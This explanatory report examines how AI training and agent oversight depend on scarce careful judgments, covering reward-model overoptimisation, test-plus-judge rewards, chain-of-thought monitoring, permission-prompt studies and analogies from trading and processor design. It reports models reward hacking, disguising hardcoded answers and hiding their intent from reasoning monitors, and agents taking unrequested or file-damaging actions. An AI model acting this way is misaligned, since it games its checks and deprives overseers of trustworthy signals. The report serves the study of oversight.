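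*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested the prediction step with more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people. In one task, people judged whether a quantity was above or below a given number, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it for another 60 seconds, and then had 180 more to give a final answer. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, over periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and could use a search engine.

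The models had to predict each person's final probability, whether or not it was right. To imitate a small budget, the researchers hid most of the slow judgments from the training data, leaving as few as 3%. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better:

| Method | Quantities, all slow judgments | Quantities, 3% | Statements, all slow judgments | Statements, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
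| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation, as in film recommendations | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Answers of similar people | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With 3% of the slow judgments, the best method kept roughly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing 50%, but that advantage was small to begin with, especially for the political statements. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same 3% without quick judgments, so it can't show how much the quick judgments contributed.

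Evans and colleagues said their dataset had serious limitations. The quick and slow answers were too similar, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The regression did as well as any other method, even though it ignored who was answering and what the question was about. An earlier pilot with paid participants had found a larger gap between quick and slow answers on questions about quantities, where the average of the quickest guesses was right 59% of the time and the average of the slowest 79%. For the same total amount of human time, the pilot's models did better with a mix that included more of the slower judgments than with mostly quick ones.

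Instead, developers mostly ask people which of two answers is better, train a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and use it to score the answers produced in training. Language models can now use the content of a question, which the 2018 models failed to do with fewer than 2,500 questions per task. But the reward model learns the judgments people made when comparing answers. If they missed a subtle error because they were in a hurry, collecting more hurried comparisons teaches the reward model to miss it more reliably.

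### When the score rises and quality falls

Training hard against a reward model can make answers worse even as their scores improve, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, optimised against the smaller models' scores, and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

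The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far the chosen answers departed from the model's ordinary ones with a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score R followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

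R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to where it started at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
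| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's score rises in every row of the table, so nobody relying on it would know that 150 answers were enough. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both following a bell curve. An answer whose score is one point above average then has a true quality that is above average by

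Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real, so quality never falls. Quality falls only if errors grow among the highest-scoring answers, for example because those answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The heart drugs that corrected patients' heartbeats but raised their death rate were the same kind of failure.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, gave no better trade-off than stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in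 methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth.

A newer experiment measured how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

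√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Optimisation picks the best of many answers, so it runs into the same slow growth as screening many cases. M comparisons contain only enough information to pick from a limited number of answers. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks selecting for the reward model's mistakes.

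On this curve, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 gives as much improvement as increasing them from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion. The formula fitted the smallest model's results very closely (R² = 0.992), but a plain logarithm did almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is more certain than the curve's exact shape. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise by reversing about a third of the labels. They didn't test human preferences or train a model by reinforcement learning. They also defined the large model's preferences as correct, so the curve leaves out any error that the labellers share.

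When a model is trained on the fast score, developers can still use a modest number of slow checks to decide which stage of training to keep. If careful reviewers compare ten stages with the original model on 500 questions each, they make 5,000 judgments and learn each stage's win rate to within about 4 percentage points.

### Forecasts that can't wait for their outcomes

A program can check some properties of an answer exactly, and no amount of training makes such a check less accurate. But these properties may be only a small part of what matters.

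In forecasting, for example, a model might put the chance that a bill will pass by June at 70% and, when asked separately, the chance that it won't at 50%. We can tell that at least one answer is wrong months before the outcome is known, because the two should add up to 100%. The second answer implies a 50% chance of passing. Averaging that with the first gives a 60% chance that the bill will pass and a 40% chance that it won't.

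This repair improves the forecast whatever happens. If the bill passes, the total squared error of the two answers falls from 0.34 to 0.32. If it fails, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.72. For any two answers p and q to a question and its opposite, the saving is

(p + q − 1)² / 2

The developer knows this reduction in error on the day of the forecast. The remaining error is much larger here, and the developer can measure it only after the outcome is known. Other checks work the same way. A bill can't be more likely to pass by March than by June, and the chance that it passes must equal the chance that it passes and is vetoed plus the chance that it passes and isn't vetoed.

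Consistency is more useful for exposing a bad forecaster than for training a good one. A model rewarded only for giving a question and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100% could answer 50% to everything. Under more elaborate checks, it could invent one detailed future and assign it 100% probability, which would be perfectly consistent but almost certainly wrong. Developers can also reward accuracy by training on past questions with known outcomes, but those outcomes may already be in the model's training data, the same kind of leak that spoils a backtest. Using questions about future events avoids the leak, but developers must then wait months for the outcomes.

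### Combining tests with a judge

Many training tasks in programming and mathematics have automatic checks too, such as tests that the code must pass. These checks say nothing about whether the code is readable or whether the model passed the tests honestly, so a developer may add a model that judges the work. An invented example shows what the combination can do:

| Solution | Tests | Judge | Tests × judge |
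|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Polished but wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stores the expected answers, openly | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stores the expected answers, disguised | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Used alone, the tests give full marks to both kinds of cheating, and the judge gives polished but broken code as high a score as correct code. Multiplying the two scores lowers the reward for undisguised cheating and for broken code, but disguised cheating still earns as much as honest work. If disguised cheating is easier than solving the task, training will tend to produce it.

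OpenAI's experiment in *CoT Monitoring* tested a combination of this sort on programming tasks. The judge was a model that read the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. Agents often stated there that they planned to cheat, and monitoring this reasoning could catch far more cheating than monitoring only actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could monitor the stronger o3-mini this way. (Reading a plan to cheat is easier than judging the finished work, so the factor-of-two limit on weak judges need not apply.)

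When OpenAI added the monitor's verdict to the reward, light optimisation made agents more capable and better aligned. Under heavier optimisation, the agents learned to hide their intent in their reasoning, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Thezvi concludes that developers should reward only the final result and keep whatever they use to detect cheating out of the reward. Developers would then lose the early improvement, but if they trained on the monitor's verdict, they couldn't use the same monitor to find out when agents start hiding their intent.

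### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has reported what happened when a developer did this by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a *reward hack*, a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Three things changed over the course of training:

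- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared, fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew by the same 26%. The model would have gone from 89 open and 11 silent hacks to 80 open and 46 silent ones. A monitor that catches every hack mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would raise 10% fewer alarms, but it would miss four times as many hacks and its miss rate would more than triple. A monitor that only counted hacking-related words would make the model appear to have improved even more.

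In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, at least in that run. The rise in hacking may have had another cause, since a model can learn more shortcuts during training even without a penalty on its reasoning. Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions. To a company that had only the reasoning, the model would have appeared to be hacking less.

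Anthropic has had similar accidents in models it did release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic took a long time to notice. Redwood Research argues that the exposure makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence that a model isn't misbehaving. This matters for any overseer who relies on that evidence, as OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor of coding sessions partly does. Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely on it much.

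The accidents may not be the main way training affects what models write in their reasoning. Redwood Research's Ryan guesses that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers, so training pressure on the answers also affects the reasoning. If so, keeping the reasoning out of the reward reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Finding such errors needn't take long. Inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would almost certainly have revealed a fault affecting 8% of them. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For rare cases, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

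### How many careful judgments a run can afford

Some judgments are beyond people however long they take, but the limit is often time. The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand most actions of the first very powerful AI systems if they spent long enough on each one. A developer can't do that for every action, so the time reviewers have for each one determines how subtle a problem they can find.

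Suppose a developer has $10 million for reviewers who cost $100 an hour:

| Number of reviews | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1 hour |
| 10,000 | 10 hours |

Suppose that 1% of a coding model's solutions contain a security flaw that takes five hours to find. A million six-minute reviews would pass about 10,000 flawed solutions, and training would reward the model for all of them. Ten thousand long reviews would find about 100 flaws. Whether 100 examples are enough to change the model's behaviour depends on how much it learns from each one. The post's main argument for fewer, better labels is that larger models may learn more from each example, though it presents this as an open question that needs research.

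The curve that Aouad and colleagues measured gives some support to buying fewer labels. Cutting 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 would lose about a third of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. That loss could be worth accepting if the remaining labels revealed errors that quick reviewers all miss. But the number of labels can only be cut so far, since the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

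The post distinguishes two limits on reviews, throughput and latency. Spending more money increases the number of reviews but doesn't make a ten-hour review finish sooner. The post notes that late labels make training less effective when the model is learning from its own recent attempts.

A developer could let the quick scorer reward most attempts and carefully audit a random 1%. As with applicants who lie about their assets, a large enough penalty removes the incentive to cheat. At a 1% audit rate, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the reward for the shortcut. Unlike a bank facing a thief, a developer can set any penalty. But the model would still be rewarded for 99 shortcuts out of 100 and receive a huge penalty for the other, which is a very noisy signal to learn from. Retraining the scorer on the audit results would apply each finding to many attempts, provided the results arrive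 before the model has switched to a different shortcut.

Some of the careful labels should never influence training. Redwood Research warns that penalising the hacks reviewers find may leave the ones they miss, so the labels used for training gradually become a poor test of the trained model. The separate set can be small. As in Deng's fraud audits, if reviewers check about 300 random attempts by the finished model and find no hacks, the estimated rate of recognisable hacks is below about 1%.

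## Studies of people who must approve at speed

Many of the systems described so far rely on a person for the final check, but someone who approves an AI agent's command within seconds may add little to the agent's own decision. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it, and they judge oversight by how much harm it prevents. A permission prompt gives the user the power to stop an action. Researchers can test whether a quick approval also involves understanding by planting a bad request and counting how many people refuse it.

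### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

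The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a company had used both the classifier and a human, and stopped any command that either one refused, it would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%) instead of the 937 (89.0%) that the classifier would have blocked alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

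The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit is the obvious explanation, but a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has some reason to expect another harmless one. In addition, people who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be more common among the testers who reached 50.

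Sampling error is small, and the true rate for testers like these is probably between 12% and 16%. It is less clear how well the result applies to other people. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a company's database. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

The experiment measures vigilance more than ordinary judgment. Because the command was clearly dangerous, most of the testers who approved it had probably not read it properly. Many real requests are harder to judge. For example, a developer who reads every word can still be wrong about whether "clean up the project" covers deleting an old folder. The experiment also counted only misses. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for these sessions.

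### Single prompts and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But suppose users let through 86.4% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, and 97% of requests overall. Then about 0.089% of approved requests would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all requests, which is a small reduction for a step that interrupts the user every time.

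Many people avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, so some may have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong.

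*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that skipped or unclear approval prompts contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. The agent was acting with automatic approval in 80 of these reports, and the prompt did not make the effect clear in 31, with a few reports involving both. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. These reports cannot show how often people bypass prompts without harm.

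Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, which they know better than anyone else. To judge a command, they have to work out what it will do on their machine, and its text may not be enough to tell them, as with the harmless twins that Wu and colleagues built.

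The contrast suggests asking people for fewer and larger decisions. At eight seconds each, 50 prompts take nearly seven minutes, which a developer could instead spend reading one plan properly. But the 39% doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans, because they also reject plans to ask for a different design. Approving a good plan also doesn't stop an agent from departing from it later.

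### A test of fewer decisions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of dividing up the decisions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

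One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 requested actions and left the other 10 to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Time per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
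|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model handles some actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Four rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including the rules | 39.6% |

When a model handled some of the actions, people spent about 12 seconds on each remaining prompt instead of 8, but blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions. With 34 people in one group and 44 in the other, the difference in blocking could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that people made better decisions when they had fewer to make.

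The group with rules did worst. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. After adjustment, Yan estimates that the rules group blocked 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than that group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is a little weaker than a fully randomised one because some of the rules group joined in a later round of recruitment that had no other groups.

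A larger decision therefore isn't necessarily better. A plan concerns the task the user has in mind, while a rule about deleting things has to cover cases the user hasn't thought of yet.

Even so, all three groups caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so refusing was a normal part of the job, while the testers had only one dangerous command to find in a whole session. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered most.

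### What developers do with their own agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise software agents. The developers set limits before the work began, planned tasks with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched it work. Those who looked at its reasoning or its log of actions usually just glanced at them. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one developer described having to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

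The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Here it is strongest where the person is least able to catch a mistake. Tests are a better check, but if the agent wrote them, they may repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

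Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made watching less necessary. Later surveys suggest that live supervision is more common than these interviews imply. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52% said they check the result at the end. However, people who say they intervene when necessary may not watch closely enough to notice when they should.

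In the same survey, about 48% of people said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If 48% of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The testers and the survey respondents are different people, but people probably overstate how careful they are.

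Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers careful about approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after the study accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

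#### Time, volume and trust

Developers often blame a lack of time for not checking agents closely. Salerno and colleagues list time pressure among the factors that affect how closely people supervise an agent. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that checking every step is "not scalable if I have to move fast". Wu and colleagues cite older research on automation, in which people monitored a machine less closely when they were busy with other tasks.

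A tight deadline, a long queue of requests and trust in the machine often occur together, but they call for different remedies. More time helps with a tight deadline, fewer requests help with a long queue, and evidence of where the machine fails may help with excessive trust. Yan's experiment partly separates the queue from the deadline, because it changed the number of prompts without changing the time allowed. The prompts also described each action without recommending it, which put less pressure on people to approve.

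None of these studies randomly assigned time limits while keeping the number of requests and the machine's advice the same, so they can't show how many of the missed commands people would have caught with more time.

### Why a more reliable AI makes vigilance expensive

Not checking can also be a rational response to a machine that is nearly always right. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox: as an AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to motivate people to check it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Their model makes these assumptions:

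- The AI gives a wrong answer with probability p.
- A reviewer chooses an amount of effort e. More effort catches a larger share q(e) of the AI's errors, but costs the reviewer c(e).
- If the AI is right, effort makes no difference to the answer.
- The employer can't observe effort, so pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct.
- The reviewer chooses the effort that leaves the most pay after subtracting its cost.
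- Pay can't be negative, so the employer can't fine the reviewer.

Suppose the employer pays R for each correct answer. Extra effort earns the reviewer more only when the AI is wrong, so the reviewer increases effort until

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, which gives e = Rp. To have half of the errors caught, the employer must therefore offer R = 0.5/p. The table adds an invented loss of 10,000 for each error that gets through:

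| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Loss avoided per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 500 |
| 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 5 |

At an error rate of 1%, the employer roughly breaks even. At 0.1%, it would have to pay 500 per answer to avoid an average loss of 5, so it gives up on checking. Checking would still be well worth doing, since the reviewer's effort costs only 0.125 per answer. But the employer can't affordably get the reviewer to check by paying for correct answers, because a reviewer who does nothing earns nearly as much.

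More complicated bonuses don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that bases pay on correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The result covers random spot checks of ordinary work and comparisons between reviewers.

This result depends on the ban on fines. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of 500 for each wrong answer would motivate the reviewer as well as a payment of 500 for each correct one. If the reviewer caught half of the errors, the fines would average only 0.25 per answer, but few people would want a job in which one missed error costs 2,000 times that.

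When a developer supervises her own agent, reading a request helps only if the request is bad, so the benefit of reading each one falls as the agent improves. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to verify, and finds that tiny differences in the ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour. An average approval rate could therefore combine people who check nearly everything with people who check almost nothing.

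In these models, people weigh the effort of attention against its benefits, but habit may matter just as much. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were no less dangerous late in a session, so the model can explain the fall from 17% to 5% only if testers came to believe that such commands were rarer.

### Remedies for habitual approval

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. If a share ρ of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is b, the simple version of the model gives e = ρb, whatever the AI's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the reviewer again catches half of the errors, and the bonuses average 0.25 per task instead of 500. The employer must also pay for preparing the planted tasks and for the time people spend on them.

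Planting errors works only if reviewers can't recognise them without doing the check. The AI's real past mistakes are the hardest to recognise, but an employer needs a supply of them. In simulations, planted errors reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. But the simulated reviewers followed the model's assumptions, so the savings with real people could be quite different.

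Anthropic's experiment shows that planting a dangerous permission prompt can be safe, because only the displayed text has to change. The experiment measured vigilance this way but didn't test whether bonuses or feedback improve it. A company could test the effect of feedback by giving half of its developers regular planted prompts with immediate feedback, then comparing how many dangerous commands each half catches a month later.

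Another remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think* that interfaces that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues class this work with controlled studies that mostly use artificial tasks. In a permission system, before seeing any requests, the user might list the files and services a task should need. The system would then ask only about requests outside the list. Unlike the broad rules in Yan's experiment, this list would apply to a single task that the user has just thought about.

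Clearer requests may help too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, without close review. The association was modest, and it may exist because careful people both inspect comparisons and review risky actions closely. Wharton suggests making AI predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so reviewers know where to concentrate.

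Audits of past approvals can show what people let through, but only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. A small random sample of approvals will probably include no harmful cases. An auditor could still learn from each sampled approval by asking the person who gave it, on the same day, what the action did. Someone who can't answer probably didn't check the action, even if it was harmless.

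## Cases in which a check gave way to speed or was given time

A company or industry can drop a check to save time, much as one person can approve a command without reading it. Researchers can't run trials of such decisions, so the evidence comes from regulators' findings, technical reports and journalism. These accounts can show how someone shortened or skipped a check, what the saved time was worth to them, and what brought the check back, but not how often this happens.

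### Stock orders without a broker's checks

Orders reach a US stock exchange under the identifier of a member broker, which is legally responsible for them. By 2009, some brokers were letting fast traders send orders under the brokers' identifiers without any checks, a practice known as "naked" access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily share trading. The figure is rough, since one broker put the range at 10% to 38%.

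Skipping the checks appealed to traders because they were sending orders in thousandths or even millionths of a second, and a check on each order slowed them down.

The SEC argued that errors could now build up too fast for a later check. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, which would be an excellent response time for a bank's fraud team, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

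The SEC also worried about competition. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, but they could lose customers to brokers that did, and might eventually have to offer it too.

Nearly all of the 47 people and firms that commented supported the rule's aim, but many objected to its costs. Some said the extra delay would make certain small firms' trading programs useless and leave fewer traders in the market. The SEC estimated that the technology would cost an average broker about $51,000 at first and $47,000 a year afterwards. Three commenters gave figures between $500,000 and more than $2 million. The SEC replied that most brokers already had suitable checks, which lowered the average. It accepted that the rule would slow trading and might drive out some small brokers, but judged the protection worth it.

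One commenter proposed counting only completed trades towards a customer's limit, which would have made the limit an after-the-fact check. The SEC refused, but it let brokers use a prediction in the fast check. They could discount open orders by the estimated chance that the orders would go through, as long as they kept comparing those estimates with what happened.

The final rule required brokers to have automatic checks for errors that do damage in seconds. The checks had to reject an order before it reached the market if it exceeded a financial limit or looked like a mistake. Each broker had to control these checks itself, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. Surveillance for fraud and market manipulation, which take longer to recognise, could still happen after the trade.

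### What Knight Capital's checks missed

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning, a year after it became subject to the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges.

In July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers in Knight's router. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but a change in 2005 disabled this feature, and Knight never retested the code. On 1 August, the new system's settings switched the old code on. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

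Knight's checks against mistaken orders came before the router, so they covered the 212 ordinary orders that went in but not the millions the router sent out. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the router almost immediately.

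Knight relied instead on an after-the-fact monitor that sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. While the router was still trading, the technical team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router.

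In the 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff an early warning, in the form of 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff did not act on them.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, a violation that Knight's own compliance review had missed. The reviewers had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. After a different error lost Knight $7.5 million in 2011, the firm had mainly fixed that particular problem. Because the SEC found a violation, the case doesn't show that a broker following the rule would have suffered the same loss. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule, in which Knight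 neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Processors that ran ahead of a permission check

A computer's memory holds data that ordinary programs must not read, such as other programs' passwords. The processor checks permission whenever a program tries to read a location, but waiting for the check would take time. Many processors therefore fetched the data and ran the next few instructions before the check finished, then discarded the results if it failed.

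Like Kung and Robinson's optimistic method for databases, this is safe only if discarding the work removes every trace of it. In January 2018, researchers published an attack called Meltdown, which exploited a trace that remained:

1. A program tries to read a forbidden byte, and the processor fetches it before the permission check finishes.
2. The next instruction uses the byte's value, a number from 0 to 255, to choose which of 256 locations in the program's own memory to read. The processor copies that location into its cache, a small, fast store for recently used data.
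3. The permission check fails. The processor discards the byte and the result of the second read, but leaves the cache as it is.
4. The program times how long it takes to read each of the 256 locations. The one in the cache is faster, and its position gives the value of the forbidden byte.

The permission check worked correctly every time, but it finished after the secret had affected something the program could measure. The flaw affected most Intel processors of the previous two decades.

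The main repair for Meltdown changed operating systems so that most of the protected memory was no longer mapped while an ordinary program ran. This added work every time a program called the operating system. In Intel's server tests in January 2018, the repairs for Meltdown and a related flaw, Spectre, slowed ordinary calculations by 0% to 2%, a simulated brokerage by 4% and one test of heavy writing to storage by 18%. Brendan Gregg, an engineer at Netflix, expected the Meltdown repair alone to slow the company's servers by 0.1% to 6%.

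Those figures measure how much adding protection slowed existing chips, not how much time the original design saved. AMD's processors also ran instructions early, but didn't let a program use protected data before the permission check, so Meltdown didn't affect them. Intel later built protection into its new processors. Much of the slowdown therefore came from adding the check late.

### Instant payments and the power to wait

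Transfers between British banks once took up to three working days. Since 2008, the Faster Payments system has moved most of them within seconds, which leaves banks and customers less time to notice a scam. A thief who persuades someone to send money can pass it through several other accounts before the victim calls the bank. Confirming the customer's identity doesn't prevent the scam, because the customer authorised the payment.

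The law normally requires British banks to complete a transfer by the end of the next working day. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to take until the end of the fourth working day if it needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay, unless that would be unlawful, and cover any resulting interest or charges.

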